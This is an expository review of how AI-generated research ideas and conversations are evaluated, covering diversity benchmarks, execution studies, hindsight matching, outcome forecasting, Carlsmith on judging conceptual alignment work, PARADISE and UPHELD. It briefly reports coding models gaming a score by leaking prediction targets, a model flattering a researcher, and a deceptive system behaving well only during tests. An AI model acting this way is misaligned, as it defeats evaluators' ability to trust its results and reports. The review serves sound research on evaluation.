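A researcher can also sort answers into groups and count the groups, instead of measuring distance. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one.

Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model on 1,000 of them. The model agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100 pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix. A program uses this model to compare each new answer with one member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none do. Errors can build up because the tenth answer may require nine comparisons, and a single false match can prevent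 a new idea from being counted as new.

Since a count ignores quality, NoveltyBench also has a utility score. It assumes a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability p, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8. If uᵢ is a model judge's mark for answer i, and dᵢ is 1 for a new answer and 0 for a repeat, then the utility of k answers is

(d₁u₁ + p d₂u₂ + p² d₃u₃ + … + pᵏ⁻¹ dₖuₖ) × (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)

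Ten different games that each score 8 marks have a utility of 8, while one such game repeated ten times has a utility of only 1.8. But the formula adds up the marks of all the distinct answers instead of using only the best one. If neither source A nor source B repeated itself, the formula would rate A above B however many ideas the user took.

### Asking until the ideas run out

McLaughlin, Uppuluri and colleagues, in *AidanBench*, test how long a model can keep going. The early code, of which uithub has a copy, contains 25 questions such as "How might you use a brick and a blanket?" The program shows the model its previous answers and asks for a new one. It stops when a model judge finds an answer incoherent, or when the answer is too close to an earlier one. Each answer adds its novelty to the score:

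novelty = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to any previous answer)

A later version, described in SourcePulse's *AidanBench* summary, counts the valid answers instead.

Early AidanBench scores had a correlation of only 0.188 with scores on Chatbot Arena, so a model that wins votes on single replies won't necessarily give many different answers to one question. The test has flaws, though. One failed answer ends a question, even if the model could have given twenty more good ones. Any coherent answer passes, so many dull ideas score higher than a few excellent ones. Some questions, such as the request for a number between π and 4, also have endless trivial answers.

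In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, Gwern suggests related tests that need no human marking. In one, a model freely associates words and is scored on the number of different words and the time until the first repeat. In another, a program adds a random object or name to the prompt and measures how widely the embeddings of the replies spread out. The spread would be small if the model kept returning to the same few ideas whatever the program added.

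### Divergent-thinking tests

Psychologists were counting people's ideas long before anyone tested language models. The best-known test is the Alternative Uses Test of the American psychologist J. P. Guilford, which asks for as many unusual uses as possible for an everyday object, such as a paperclip, within a time limit. It measures what Guilford called divergent thinking, or producing many varied answers, as opposed to finding one correct answer. Markers usually score it on four qualities:

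- fluency, the number of ideas
- flexibility, the number of different categories they cover
- originality, how unusual they are
- elaboration, how much detail they contain

A traditional way to automate the originality score is to measure how far the answer is in meaning from the object. Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues report in *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* that model judges score originality far better. In their own experiment, four models rated 300 uses for five objects, and the ratings correlated above 0.77 with the expected order. However, that order came from the prompts, not from people's ratings. Uses that a model wrote after repeated demands to do better counted as highly creative, including "constructing makeshift micro-surgical sutures" from a cotton swab.

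*Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts Guilford's framework to science. In its benchmark, LiveIdeaBench, a model gets a single keyword and must write a scientific idea in at most 100 words. The paper tests 41 models on 1,180 keywords from 22 fields. Three models from a panel of ten score each idea from 1 to 10 for originality, feasibility and clarity.

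LiveIdeaBench uses two of Guilford's terms differently. For fluency, a judge compares a model's ideas on the same keyword and gives 1 if they are identical, 4 if they are similar, 7 if they are different approaches to similar problems, and 10 if they address different problems. This is closer to Guilford's flexibility than to a count of ideas. Flexibility is the score at the 30th percentile across keywords, averaged over the other four qualities, so a model that used one reliable formula for every field could score well.

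Scores on LiveIdeaBench had a correlation of 0.357 with scores on LiveBench, a general test of reasoning, mathematics and coding. The small model QwQ-32B-preview came fourth from last on LiveBench but scored about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on LiveIdeaBench. Ruan and colleagues conclude that general ability is a poor predictor of scientific ideation. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.02 to 0.62, so the link could be almost absent or fairly strong. Errors by the model judges would also make it look weaker than it is, and Ruan and colleagues checked the judges against human experts in only one field, partial differential equations.

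Ruan and colleagues cite research in which tests of divergent thinking explained only a limited part of what people went on to create, so even a perfect score would leave much unknown.

### Sameness within one model

On NoveltyBench, most large models repeated themselves heavily. Zhang and colleagues sent each of 1,100 prompts to 20 models ten times, in separate conversations. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five replies shown in the paper, while eight people at the researchers' institution each named a different car.

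Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is harsh in one respect, because one person asked eight times would probably also name the same car each time. It is fair for studying what happens when millions of people consult the same model.

Smaller models often gave more varied answers. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.66 distinct answers, and the largest gave 3.03. Some of this variety had little value. Llama 3.2 1B gave the highest number of distinct answers, 6.74, but had a lower utility score than the much larger Llama 3.1 405B.

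### Sameness across users and models

If many people use the same model, each may get better ideas while the group's ideas grow more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, which Ruan and colleagues summarise, some writers could use a model's ideas for a short story. Readers judged their stories more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but the stories were more alike than those written without help. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar result for brainstorming. Each person using ChatGPT came up with more ideas, but different users' ideas were more alike because the model had suggested similar things to them.

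Switching to another company's model may not add much variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of open-ended requests from real use, and reported that models repeat themselves and also give answers much like those of other models. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different providers proposed similar solutions, mostly digital and technological ones. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared three years of models and found signs that their outputs are converging, but it calls its findings preliminary and did not compare repeated outputs from each model.

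*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of the evidence in "Artificial Hivemind". The best-known example in that paper is that replies to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the replies with several methods, including labeling what each one compares time to, and none of them supported that description.

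Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline in "Artificial Hivemind", which compared the similarity of replies to one prompt with the similarity of replies to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will always resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, however inventive they are. With a stricter baseline, much of the apparent sameness disappeared, though some remained. They do not claim to settle whether the hivemind is real.

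A better baseline is what different people write in response to the same prompt. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that made this comparison using standard creativity tests. Individual models did about as well as individual people, but the models' answers as a group were much less varied, even across model families. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that ideas from separate sessions with a model tend to be less diverse than ideas from separate people. The evidence that models produce similar ideas is therefore stronger than the disputed example suggests, but how similar the ideas appear depends heavily on the measure.

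Ideas can also be of the same type, which embeddings may miss. For example, a model could always propose combining two existing methods but name different methods each time, and an embedding program could score its ideas as varied. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorted research ideas by the gap they address and the kind of contribution they make, and found that models covered a substantially narrower range than people. However, the human ideas came from papers, so they had already passed a selection that the models' ideas had not.

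### Prompts that increase variety

Zhang and colleagues tried a standing instruction to give every user a novel answer, and also tried rewording the request each time, but both barely increased variety. Asking for a different answer while keeping the earlier ones in the conversation worked better, and three large models then roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers. This helps a user who asks repeatedly, but it doesn't make answers more varied across users who each ask once.

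Meincke and colleagues compared 35 ways of asking GPT-4 for product ideas, with ten lists of 100 ideas for each. These are some of the average similarities within a list:

| Source of the ideas | Average similarity (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.243 |
| GPT-4, working in steps | 0.255 |
| GPT-4 as an "extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 |
| GPT-4 as Steve Jobs | 0.368 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.377 |
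| GPT-4 with an article on better brainstorming | 0.387 |
| GPT-4 with information on how similar existing ideas were | 0.432 |

The successful prompt told the model to list 100 short titles, make them bolder and more different from one another, and then write the descriptions. It ran on a newer version of GPT-4 than the other prompts in the table, which may account for part of its lead. Meincke and colleagues also left out the roughly 15% of runs in which the model skipped the revision. When they used the newer version to generate about 1,200 ideas each with and without these steps, the steps cut repeats only from 13.8% to 11.7%, and the advantage had faded by about the 750th idea. Different prompts produced lists with little overlap, so combining short lists from several prompts may work better than extending one list.

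Papers on more elaborate systems report larger gains. *Nova* (2024), which plans and searches for new material in repeated rounds, produced 3.4 times as many unique novel research ideas as the same approach without the planning. IDEAFix found that prompts made individual ideas more unusual, but the ideas from the models as a group stayed within the same narrow range.

Meincke and colleagues did not test whether more variety improves the best idea. The earlier formula gives a rough answer if the extra ideas are as good on average as the others. Meincke and colleagues estimate that working in steps raises the number of available ideas from about 3,700 to 4,700. For a source like B, that would raise the expected best score by less than 0.1 points, even if the user read every idea. A gain as large as Nova's, say from 100 distinct ideas to 340, would raise the expected best score from 8.0 to 8.4.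 But if the user's judgment had a correlation of only 0.2 with quality, the idea they picked would improve by less than 0.1 points on average.

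## Checking ideas against what happened later

The most direct way to test an idea is to carry it out. This is slow and expensive, so researchers also check whether someone later published a similar idea, or ask models to forecast how an experiment will turn out.

### Researchers carry out other people's ideas

To follow up their expert-rating study, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, but wasn't told whether it came from an AI or a person. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of about 100 hours each and submitted their code with a four-page paper. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know the sources, wrote four or five reviews of each project. The researchers were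 paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so carrying out each idea cost about $2,700 before the reviews, compared with $25 for each review of a written proposal in the earlier study.

These are the average marks for the same ideas before and after execution:

| Scale | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
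| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas fell 1.88 points on effectiveness after execution, and the human ideas fell 0.05. The score was a prediction before execution and afterwards showed whether the method had beaten existing ones. A 3 meant the method mostly matched them, and a 5 meant mixed results. Neither group scored well on average after execution.

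The AI ideas' steeper fall in scores is statistically significant, but their lower final scores are not. The final averages for effectiveness differ by 0.66 points, and with only 43 ideas of very uneven quality, chance could easily produce such a gap (p = 0.27). The gap becomes significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.

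Si and colleagues argue that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes the differences in quality between ideas, which makes the signal clearer. That works only if ideas that score well before execution also tend to score well afterwards. In this study they hardly did, with a correlation for effectiveness of 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. When correlations are this low, subtracting the earlier score probably adds noise. The AI ideas started 1.17 points ahead of the human ideas and finished 0.66 behind, so their scores fell by 1.83 points more. That difference is statistically significant mainly because it is much larger than the final gap.

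Some of that early lead was probably luck. In the full rating study, AI ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness and human ideas 5.1, but among the ideas later executed, the averages were 6.0 and 4.8. If both groups had started from the full study's averages, the AI ideas' scores would have fallen about 1.0 point more than the human ideas' scores. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage after execution, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

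The written comments help explain the fall. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed the experiments would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see whether they had, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One AI idea had seemed exciting partly because it proposed ratings by native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a model judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped planned human studies in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

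The low correlations also raise doubts about rating written ideas at all. For AI ideas, excitement ratings before execution had a correlation of −0.32 with those afterwards, but with 24 ideas the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.10. The original ratings were also too noisy to predict anything well.

The study is also narrow, since the AI ideas all came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and concerned prompting, and only one person carried out each idea. People carrying out human ideas worked longer, averaging 113 hours compared with 94 for AI ideas, though reviewers gave the two groups' code the same average mark.

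### Agents run the experiments

Coding agents can test hundreds of ideas if a program can score the results. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a written idea into changes to existing code, runs the experiment and returns a score. They used it to test ideas for training a small model to do mathematics, where the starting code reached 48.0% accuracy, and for speeding up the training of a small language model, which took 35.9 minutes with the starting code.

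Three models searched for improvements over ten rounds, seeing earlier results as they went. On the mathematics problem, their ideas for new methods scored between 44.5% and 46.5% on average, so the typical idea made results worse. But the best solution reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. As with lists of ideas, the average was a poor guide to the best. On the other problem, the best solution cut the time to 19.7 minutes, while the human record was 2.1 minutes.

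A failed run doesn't always mean a bad idea. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out its own ideas for the mathematics problem, 84% produced a valid result, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 carried out the same ideas. A high score can also be misleading. During early development, models several times changed the network in ways that leaked the words it was supposed to predict, and Si and colleagues had to redesign the scoring to prevent this.

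They also trained a model using each idea's measured score as the reward. Average accuracy on the mathematics problem rose from 25% to 34%, with failed runs counted as zero, but the best result in each round did not improve. The model had learned to propose ideas that reliably ran. On the training-speed problem, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 proposals in the first round and 119 by the end.

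*FARS* (2026) describes a system that turns every idea it accepts into a paper. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Auto-Research* that the system ran for 228 hours and produced 100 papers. Its ideas had to concern AI, need no human annotation and fit a fixed computing budget, which would exclude both the study with native speakers and the role-playing game. Even within those limits, a finished paper may not test the idea fairly because, as Kong and colleagues point out, generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm.

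### Matching ideas to later papers

Researchers can sometimes evaluate a model's ideas using experiments that other people have already run. They give the model only the literature up to a past date, then check whether its ideas resemble papers published afterwards.

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) set the cutoff date at June 2023 and compared 200 ideas written by Llama 3.3 70B with 27,589 papers on ten AI topics from the following 30 months. For half the ideas, the model started from an existing paper and looked up related work, while for the other half it was given only the name of a topic.

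A program finds the 20 papers whose embeddings are most similar to an idea's and keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Each remaining paper p gets an impact score:

h(p) = 0.6 × ĉ(p) + 0.4 × v(p)

Here ĉ is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the least-cited paper in the collection has 0 and the most-cited has 1. The value of v is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. The idea's score is the highest h among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

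Ideas based on the literature had an average HindSight score of 0.297, and the others averaged 0.119. A model judge rated the two groups almost equally for overall quality, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of ten. Among the literature-based ideas, those the judge rated as more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores, with a correlation of −0.29. For the other ideas, the correlation was −0.14, which could be due to chance.

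The scores appear to depend more on conferences than on citations. The median literature-based idea scored 0.403. A paper at a leading conference gets 0.4 even with no citations, so the other 0.003 probably means about half a percent as many citations as the most-cited paper. An idea with more matches is also more likely to match at least one paper from a leading conference, and the literature-based ideas averaged 9.0 matches compared with 3.3.

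Most of the gap between the two groups comes from whether an idea matched anything. Of the literature-based ideas, 81% had a match, compared with 42% of the others. Among ideas with a match, the average scores were much closer, at about 0.37 and 0.28. The gap also depends on the threshold. Literature-based ideas scored 1.1 times as high as the others with a threshold of 0.93, and 3.8 times as high with 0.965.

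A more serious problem is that Llama 3.3's training data ran until December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so the model may have been trained on some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. Jiang calls this a safety margin, but the training data would have to end before the cutoff to provide one. Jiang highlights as a success an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators. The IP-Adapter paper, which has 1,397 citations, came out in August 2023, within those six months. Both groups of ideas came from the same model, so leakage alone doesn't explain the gap between them, though reading related papers may have helped the model recall later ones.

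An idea that nobody pursued scores zero, whether it was hopeless or ahead of its time. Jiang acknowledges this, and that the method favours ideas close to what researchers were already going to do. This bias also makes the negative correlation with novelty hard to interpret. Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel, but an unusual idea is less likely to have a close match among later papers even if it is good. The judge, Qwen3-32B, may also have been trained on the later papers. If so, it would rate an idea that anticipated one of them as unoriginal.

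Citations are a doubtful standard for judging ideas. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, tests whether models can predict how quickly papers gather citations. It describes citation speed as probably a flawed proxy for research taste.

### Whether a match means a better idea

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare whole collections of ideas and don't use citation counts. They had six models write over 90,000 proposals in four fields, using literature up to the end of 2025, and compared them with human papers from 2026. A model judge breaks each idea into five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each paper, it checks which parts appear in any of the five most similar proposals. Parts that papers seldom share, such as the approach, count for more.

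Even the human papers matched one another on only 11% to 14% of this weighted total. The models' proposals reached 18% of that human level on average. Proposals from the two models examined more closely shared problems and motivations with human papers far more often than approaches or plans.

In this comparison, matching more human ideas did not make a model's proposals better. Llama 4 Scout matched the most, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, while every other model scored at least 35.

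To find out whether unmatched ideas are overlooked opportunities or weak ideas, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without being told which were which. For expected success, reviewers gave AI proposals with a human match 54 out of 100 and those without a match 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker, but the two groups had almost the same overall rating, at 39 and 38, and each contained only 48 proposals. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers, so the sources were poorly hidden. Expected success is also only a prediction, and predictions of this kind had little relation to the outcome in the execution study.

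Two 2025 benchmarks, IdeaBench and AI Idea Bench 2025, score ideas against fixed targets, according to Zhong and colleagues. This makes the tests easy to repeat, but a good idea that resembles none of the targets may get no credit.

Liu and colleagues' IdeaScientist uses later papers mainly for training. They collected 14,977 papers from 2026, removed the experimental results, and rewarded their system partly for proposing the same ideas as the papers. Without the results, the reward reflects what researchers tried, not whether it worked. Another 277 of these papers supply the test problems, but the main test scores are a model judge's marks for novelty and quality. One novelty mark compares each proposal with literature from before and after the cutoff, so a proposal that anticipated a later paper could lose marks, whereas HindSight would reward it.

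### Forecasting experiments

Someone deciding which experiment to run tomorrow can't wait for later papers, but a model may be able to forecast the results. Once the experiment has run, its result shows whether the forecast was right, even though the original idea had no right answer.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested language models on 1,585 pairs of published ideas. For each pair, a model had to predict which of two methods for the same purpose had performed better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 other pairs and given a tool for finding papers was right 77% of the time. On language-processing ideas, its accuracy was 64.4%, well above that of the 25 human experts. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast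 Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained much smaller models for the same task, using data from public leaderboards.

Newer models can forecast some results without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on eight small machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds. Three models proposed changes to programs for these tasks and then carried them out, which gave 269 ideas with measured results. Five models forecast each new score after seeing the current program, the idea and the changed code.

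| Model | R² | Correct direction | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

R² is the square of r, the correlation between forecasts and results, so an R² of 0.49 means a correlation of 0.70. The last column follows from the previous section's formulas, which assume bell curves. The idea that a model ranks highest is expected to beat the average idea by r × σ × m(n), and the best idea is expected to beat it by σ × m(n). The ratio of the two is r, so the top-ranked idea is expected to have 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea, not over the current program, however many ideas there are. For example, if the average idea lowers the current program's score by 1 point and the best raises it by 2, the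 best idea is 3 points above the average. The model's choice is expected to be 2.1 points above the average, which is 1.1 points above the current program.

The figure may be too optimistic for ordinary use. Bansal and colleagues wanted plausible ideas with a wide range of results, so they asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, but a wide range makes good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. Their figures imply that a forecaster who knew only whether each idea was meant to help or harm would get the direction right about 74% of the time. Opus 5.5 wasn't told which ideas were meant to harm, but it may have recognised some that no one trying to improve the program would choose. Telling apart ideas that are all meant to help is probably harder.

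Bansal and colleagues also say that every model underestimates large changes. For example, when a score improved by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had forecast about 1.2 on average. But a forecaster who is unsure should make cautious forecasts. The figures also imply that when Opus 5.5 forecast a change of 1 standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8, so by this measure its forecasts were slightly too bold.

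Accuracy varied widely between tasks. The R² for Opus 5.5 was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Each idea was run only once, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error is chance variation in the results. Which model implemented an idea mattered little. When two models implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 58 of them. But these ideas were small, precise changes, and an open-ended idea leaves more decisions to the person or model implementing it.

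### Choosing what to run

Forecasts are useful if they lead to better results with the same computing resources. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added forecasts to an agent that had 24 hours on one processor for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step, the agent wrote 15 possible next solutions. A language model compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. Foster and colleagues scored the final results on a scale where 0 is the worst score by any agent and 1 is the best published result.

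Without forecasts, the agent averaged 0.684. With forecasts from a model that only read the candidates and earlier results, it averaged 0.711. When the model could also run short pilot experiments before most choices, the agent averaged 0.729. An agent that ran all 15 candidates and kept the best, without counting the extra time, reached 0.748. Forecasts with pilots therefore achieved about 70% of the gain available from better choices at each step. With either kind of forecast, the agent reached 0.684 after about 15 hours instead of 24.

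The evidence for the improvement is fairly thin. On a randomly chosen task, a run with forecasts beat a run without them about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals start barely above 50%. Foster and colleagues also tested only one agent design, with one language model.

A separate test gives stronger evidence for pilots, which improved predictions more than combining several models' reasoning did. Three leading models predicted which of two solutions would lead to the better result, using 1,000 pairs from earlier runs with near-ties removed. They were right 65% to 67% of the time from reading alone, and combining their reasoning raised this to 69%. Accuracy was 79% with a five-minute pilot and 84% with a four-hour one. Someone designing a role-playing game could similarly try one scene with friends before writing the whole rulebook.

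### Ideas that no experiment settles

Some research never produces a result to compare with a forecast. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in an essay on whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. It belongs to his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

Carlsmith thinks the difficulty depends on how people check the work. Sometimes they have a single measure, such as a model's error when predicting text, and can see whether a change improves it. In sciences such as biology, they interpret experiments, but can usually test the predictions that follow from a disputed interpretation. In what he calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue until they reach a view. His examples from alignment include theories of agency, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, and overall plans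 for making it safe.

He thinks people have a poor record of judging such work, and he cites the lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work is good, so it isn't clear whose judgment an AI system should match. A model may tell a researcher what they want to hear, as Demski found with his own research. In other cases, the researcher may have no idea how to assess the output.

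People often judge even proposals for experiments by opinion, as in Baig and colleagues' TASTE benchmark. One reader of their post estimated that researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

One of Carlsmith's two suggestions for strengthening evaluation is to examine the output more closely. People can split the evaluation into smaller questions and have AI systems help answer them, or listen to AI systems argue about the work. He doubts that this always works, because a large team of people with no training in physics would probably still struggle to judge new research in string theory, even after hearing AI systems debate it.

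The other way is to examine the process that produced the output. People already do this with colleagues, whose arguments they may trust partly because they know the colleagues are careful and honest. They usually have less evidence of this kind about an AI system. To get more, researchers can study how the system behaves on questions with known answers, or look for signs of deception in its internal workings. They then have to judge whether good behaviour will continue on questions that nobody can check.

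Experiments can help even if they can't settle the conceptual question. Researchers can test an evaluation method on problems with known answers and see how often it leads people to the right one. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do a great deal of this empirical work first, then use the improved methods on conceptual research. The weak point is that the methods may not transfer. A debate method that exposes errors in physics might reward eloquence in philosophy, where researchers would have no known answers to check the results against. A system that was deliberately deceiving its evaluators could also behave well during the tests, a danger Carlsmith treats separately.

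How much this matters depends on how much conceptual work alignment needs. Some people think conceptual work is almost the only work that counts, while others think it is nearly irrelevant. Carlsmith expects it to matter for making superhuman AI safe, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the best alignment researchers without major conceptual advances.

Some conceptual questions become testable later. Carlsmith notes that theories about deceptive AI began as arguments, and that researchers could test some of them once models became more capable. Such cases could be used to check an evaluator's judgment. The evaluator would read the old arguments and pick the ones it found convincing, and researchers would compare its choices with the results of the later experiments. As with HindSight, the evaluator must not have already read about the results, and this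 requirement would rule out most current models.

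## Scoring a conversation from ratings and user feedback

Researchers score open-ended conversations by asking users or outside readers for ratings, or by looking for signs of satisfaction in what users do. They use these methods because a conversation about changing jobs, for example, produces no code to run and has no later paper to compare it with. Usually only the person who had the conversation can say whether it helped, and even they may be wrong.

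### One turn, the whole conversation, or the user's goal

A rater can score a single turn, the whole conversation, or whether the user got what they came for. These scores can differ widely. Suppose a user asks for a role-playing game to play with friends who are arriving in half an hour. The model asks how many people are coming, which settings they like, whether anyone has played before, and so on. Each question is sensible, so a rater might give every turn 4 out of 5. But when her friends arrive after the eighth question, the user still doesn't have the game she came for, and she might give the whole conversation 2 out of 5.

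A conversation can also succeed even though its first turn deserves a low mark. A model might misread her first message but, after she corrects it, suggest a game that her friends play all evening.

Scores for single turns show where a conversation went wrong, but averaging them treats every turn as equally important. A rater who scores the whole conversation can decide how much each turn matters, but a developer can't tell from that score which reply to fix.

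Good scores for whole conversations are also hard to collect. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, tried to predict human ratings of conversations on ten qualities, such as empathy, relevance and trust. The ratings came from a competition, which supplied 185 conversations for development and 120 for testing. Only one person had rated each conversation, so the researchers could not check whether raters agreed. Fewer than a third of the 185 development conversations had an overall score, and the relevance scale ran to 100 in the development set but to 10 in the test set. The model judges' scores correlated only modestly with the human ratings, but the problems with the ratings make it hard to know how much of the mismatch was due to the judges.

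### PARADISE: satisfaction from success and costs

In the 1990s, researchers faced a similar problem with systems that answered spoken questions about train times. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, discuss two of them. One asked the user to confirm each detail. It made fewer mistakes, but needed 23 utterances to find a train from Turin to Milan. The other checked less and needed only 10. Which is better depends on how much users care about accuracy compared with effort, and PARADISE estimates this from their satisfaction ratings:

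performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

Here κ is task success, and each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number of repairs (utterances spent clearing up a misunderstanding). N puts the measures on the same scale by converting each into standard deviations above or below its average. People use the systems and say how satisfied they were, and a linear regression then finds the weights α and w that best predict their answers.

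To measure success, the researcher gives each test user a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan. The user and the system have to exchange four details correctly: the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time. The measure of success, κ, is the agreement between the details they exchanged and the right ones, corrected for chance in the same way as agreement between raters.

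Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for 16 users. The regression gives a weight of 0.40 to success and 0.78 to repairs. It drops the number of utterances, which rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs. The careful system is 0.24 standard deviations above average on success but 0.69 above average on repairs, so its performance is

0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44

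The quicker system scores 0.44. In this example, users mind the repairs more than they value the extra accuracy. A researcher who has the weights can predict satisfaction without asking new users, although Walker and colleagues warn that the weights may not hold for other systems or tasks.

PARADISE counts any conversation that ends with the right train as a success, because it doesn't compare the system's replies with stored ones. But it still needs an answer key for the result. Nobody could write one for the role-playing game, because there is no list of details that the user and the model must exchange, and the user may discover only halfway through that she wants a mystery. Walker and colleagues point out that even for trains, the key gives no extra credit for a better correct answer, such as an express instead of a local train. It is also less clear what should count against the system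 in an open-ended conversation, where someone may keep talking because she is enjoying it.

In later tests, PARADISE could predict users' ratings but could not distinguish between different groups of users, according to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019). Another review, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), reports that researchers now use PARADISE much less because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

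### UPHELD: comparing replies with a script

In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) set out to measure the quality of conversations that have a goal but no single right outcome. They work for Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and hired professional script writers there to write conversations about tasks such as choosing a phone, planning a trip or following a recipe. Their dataset, UPHELD, has 800 conversations averaging about 11 turns, including some from an older collection.

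At each point in a conversation, a model read everything so far and wrote the next turn. Five raters then compared its reply with the writer's, without knowing where either came from. This produced 153,578 labels. The raters answered three questions:

- Content: do the two replies give the same information? (1 to 5)
- Style: do they sound like the same person? (three levels)
- Reasonableness: is the model's reply a reasonable way to continue? (yes or no)

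Although UPHELD is meant for evaluating conversations, it scores single turns. Two of its three scales also reward likeness to the writer's reply, so that reply serves as a reference answer. A reply with a better idea than the writer's loses marks for content. Under the raters' instructions, even a reply that contains everything in the writer's version and adds relevant detail can get at most 3 out of 5. As a check, Subasic and colleagues included the writers' own replies, reworded by GPT-4o, and these received the highest marks.

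They defend the design by arguing that their conversations have well-defined tasks. There is much less room to disagree about how to make a Caesar salad, for example, than about which salad is best. To test this, they had GPT-4o write two replies at each of 100 points in UPHELD conversations and judge whether the two had similar content. It judged them similar in 93% of cases, compared with 74% for 100 open-ended questions. However, this shows only that GPT-4o tends to repeat itself, as it also did on NoveltyBench. A better test would measure how often two writers agree when they continue the same conversation independently.

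The reasonableness scale does not depend on the script, but it hardly separates the models, which all scored well above 80% of the maximum. An unreasonable reply still gets 1 point out of 5, so raters accepted more than three quarters of the replies. Subasic and colleagues also trained a version of Llama 3.1 on some of the scripts. Its content and style scores rose by about 40%, but reasonableness was much the same for all models. The training clearly taught it to write more like these writers, but there is little sign that users would find it more helpful.

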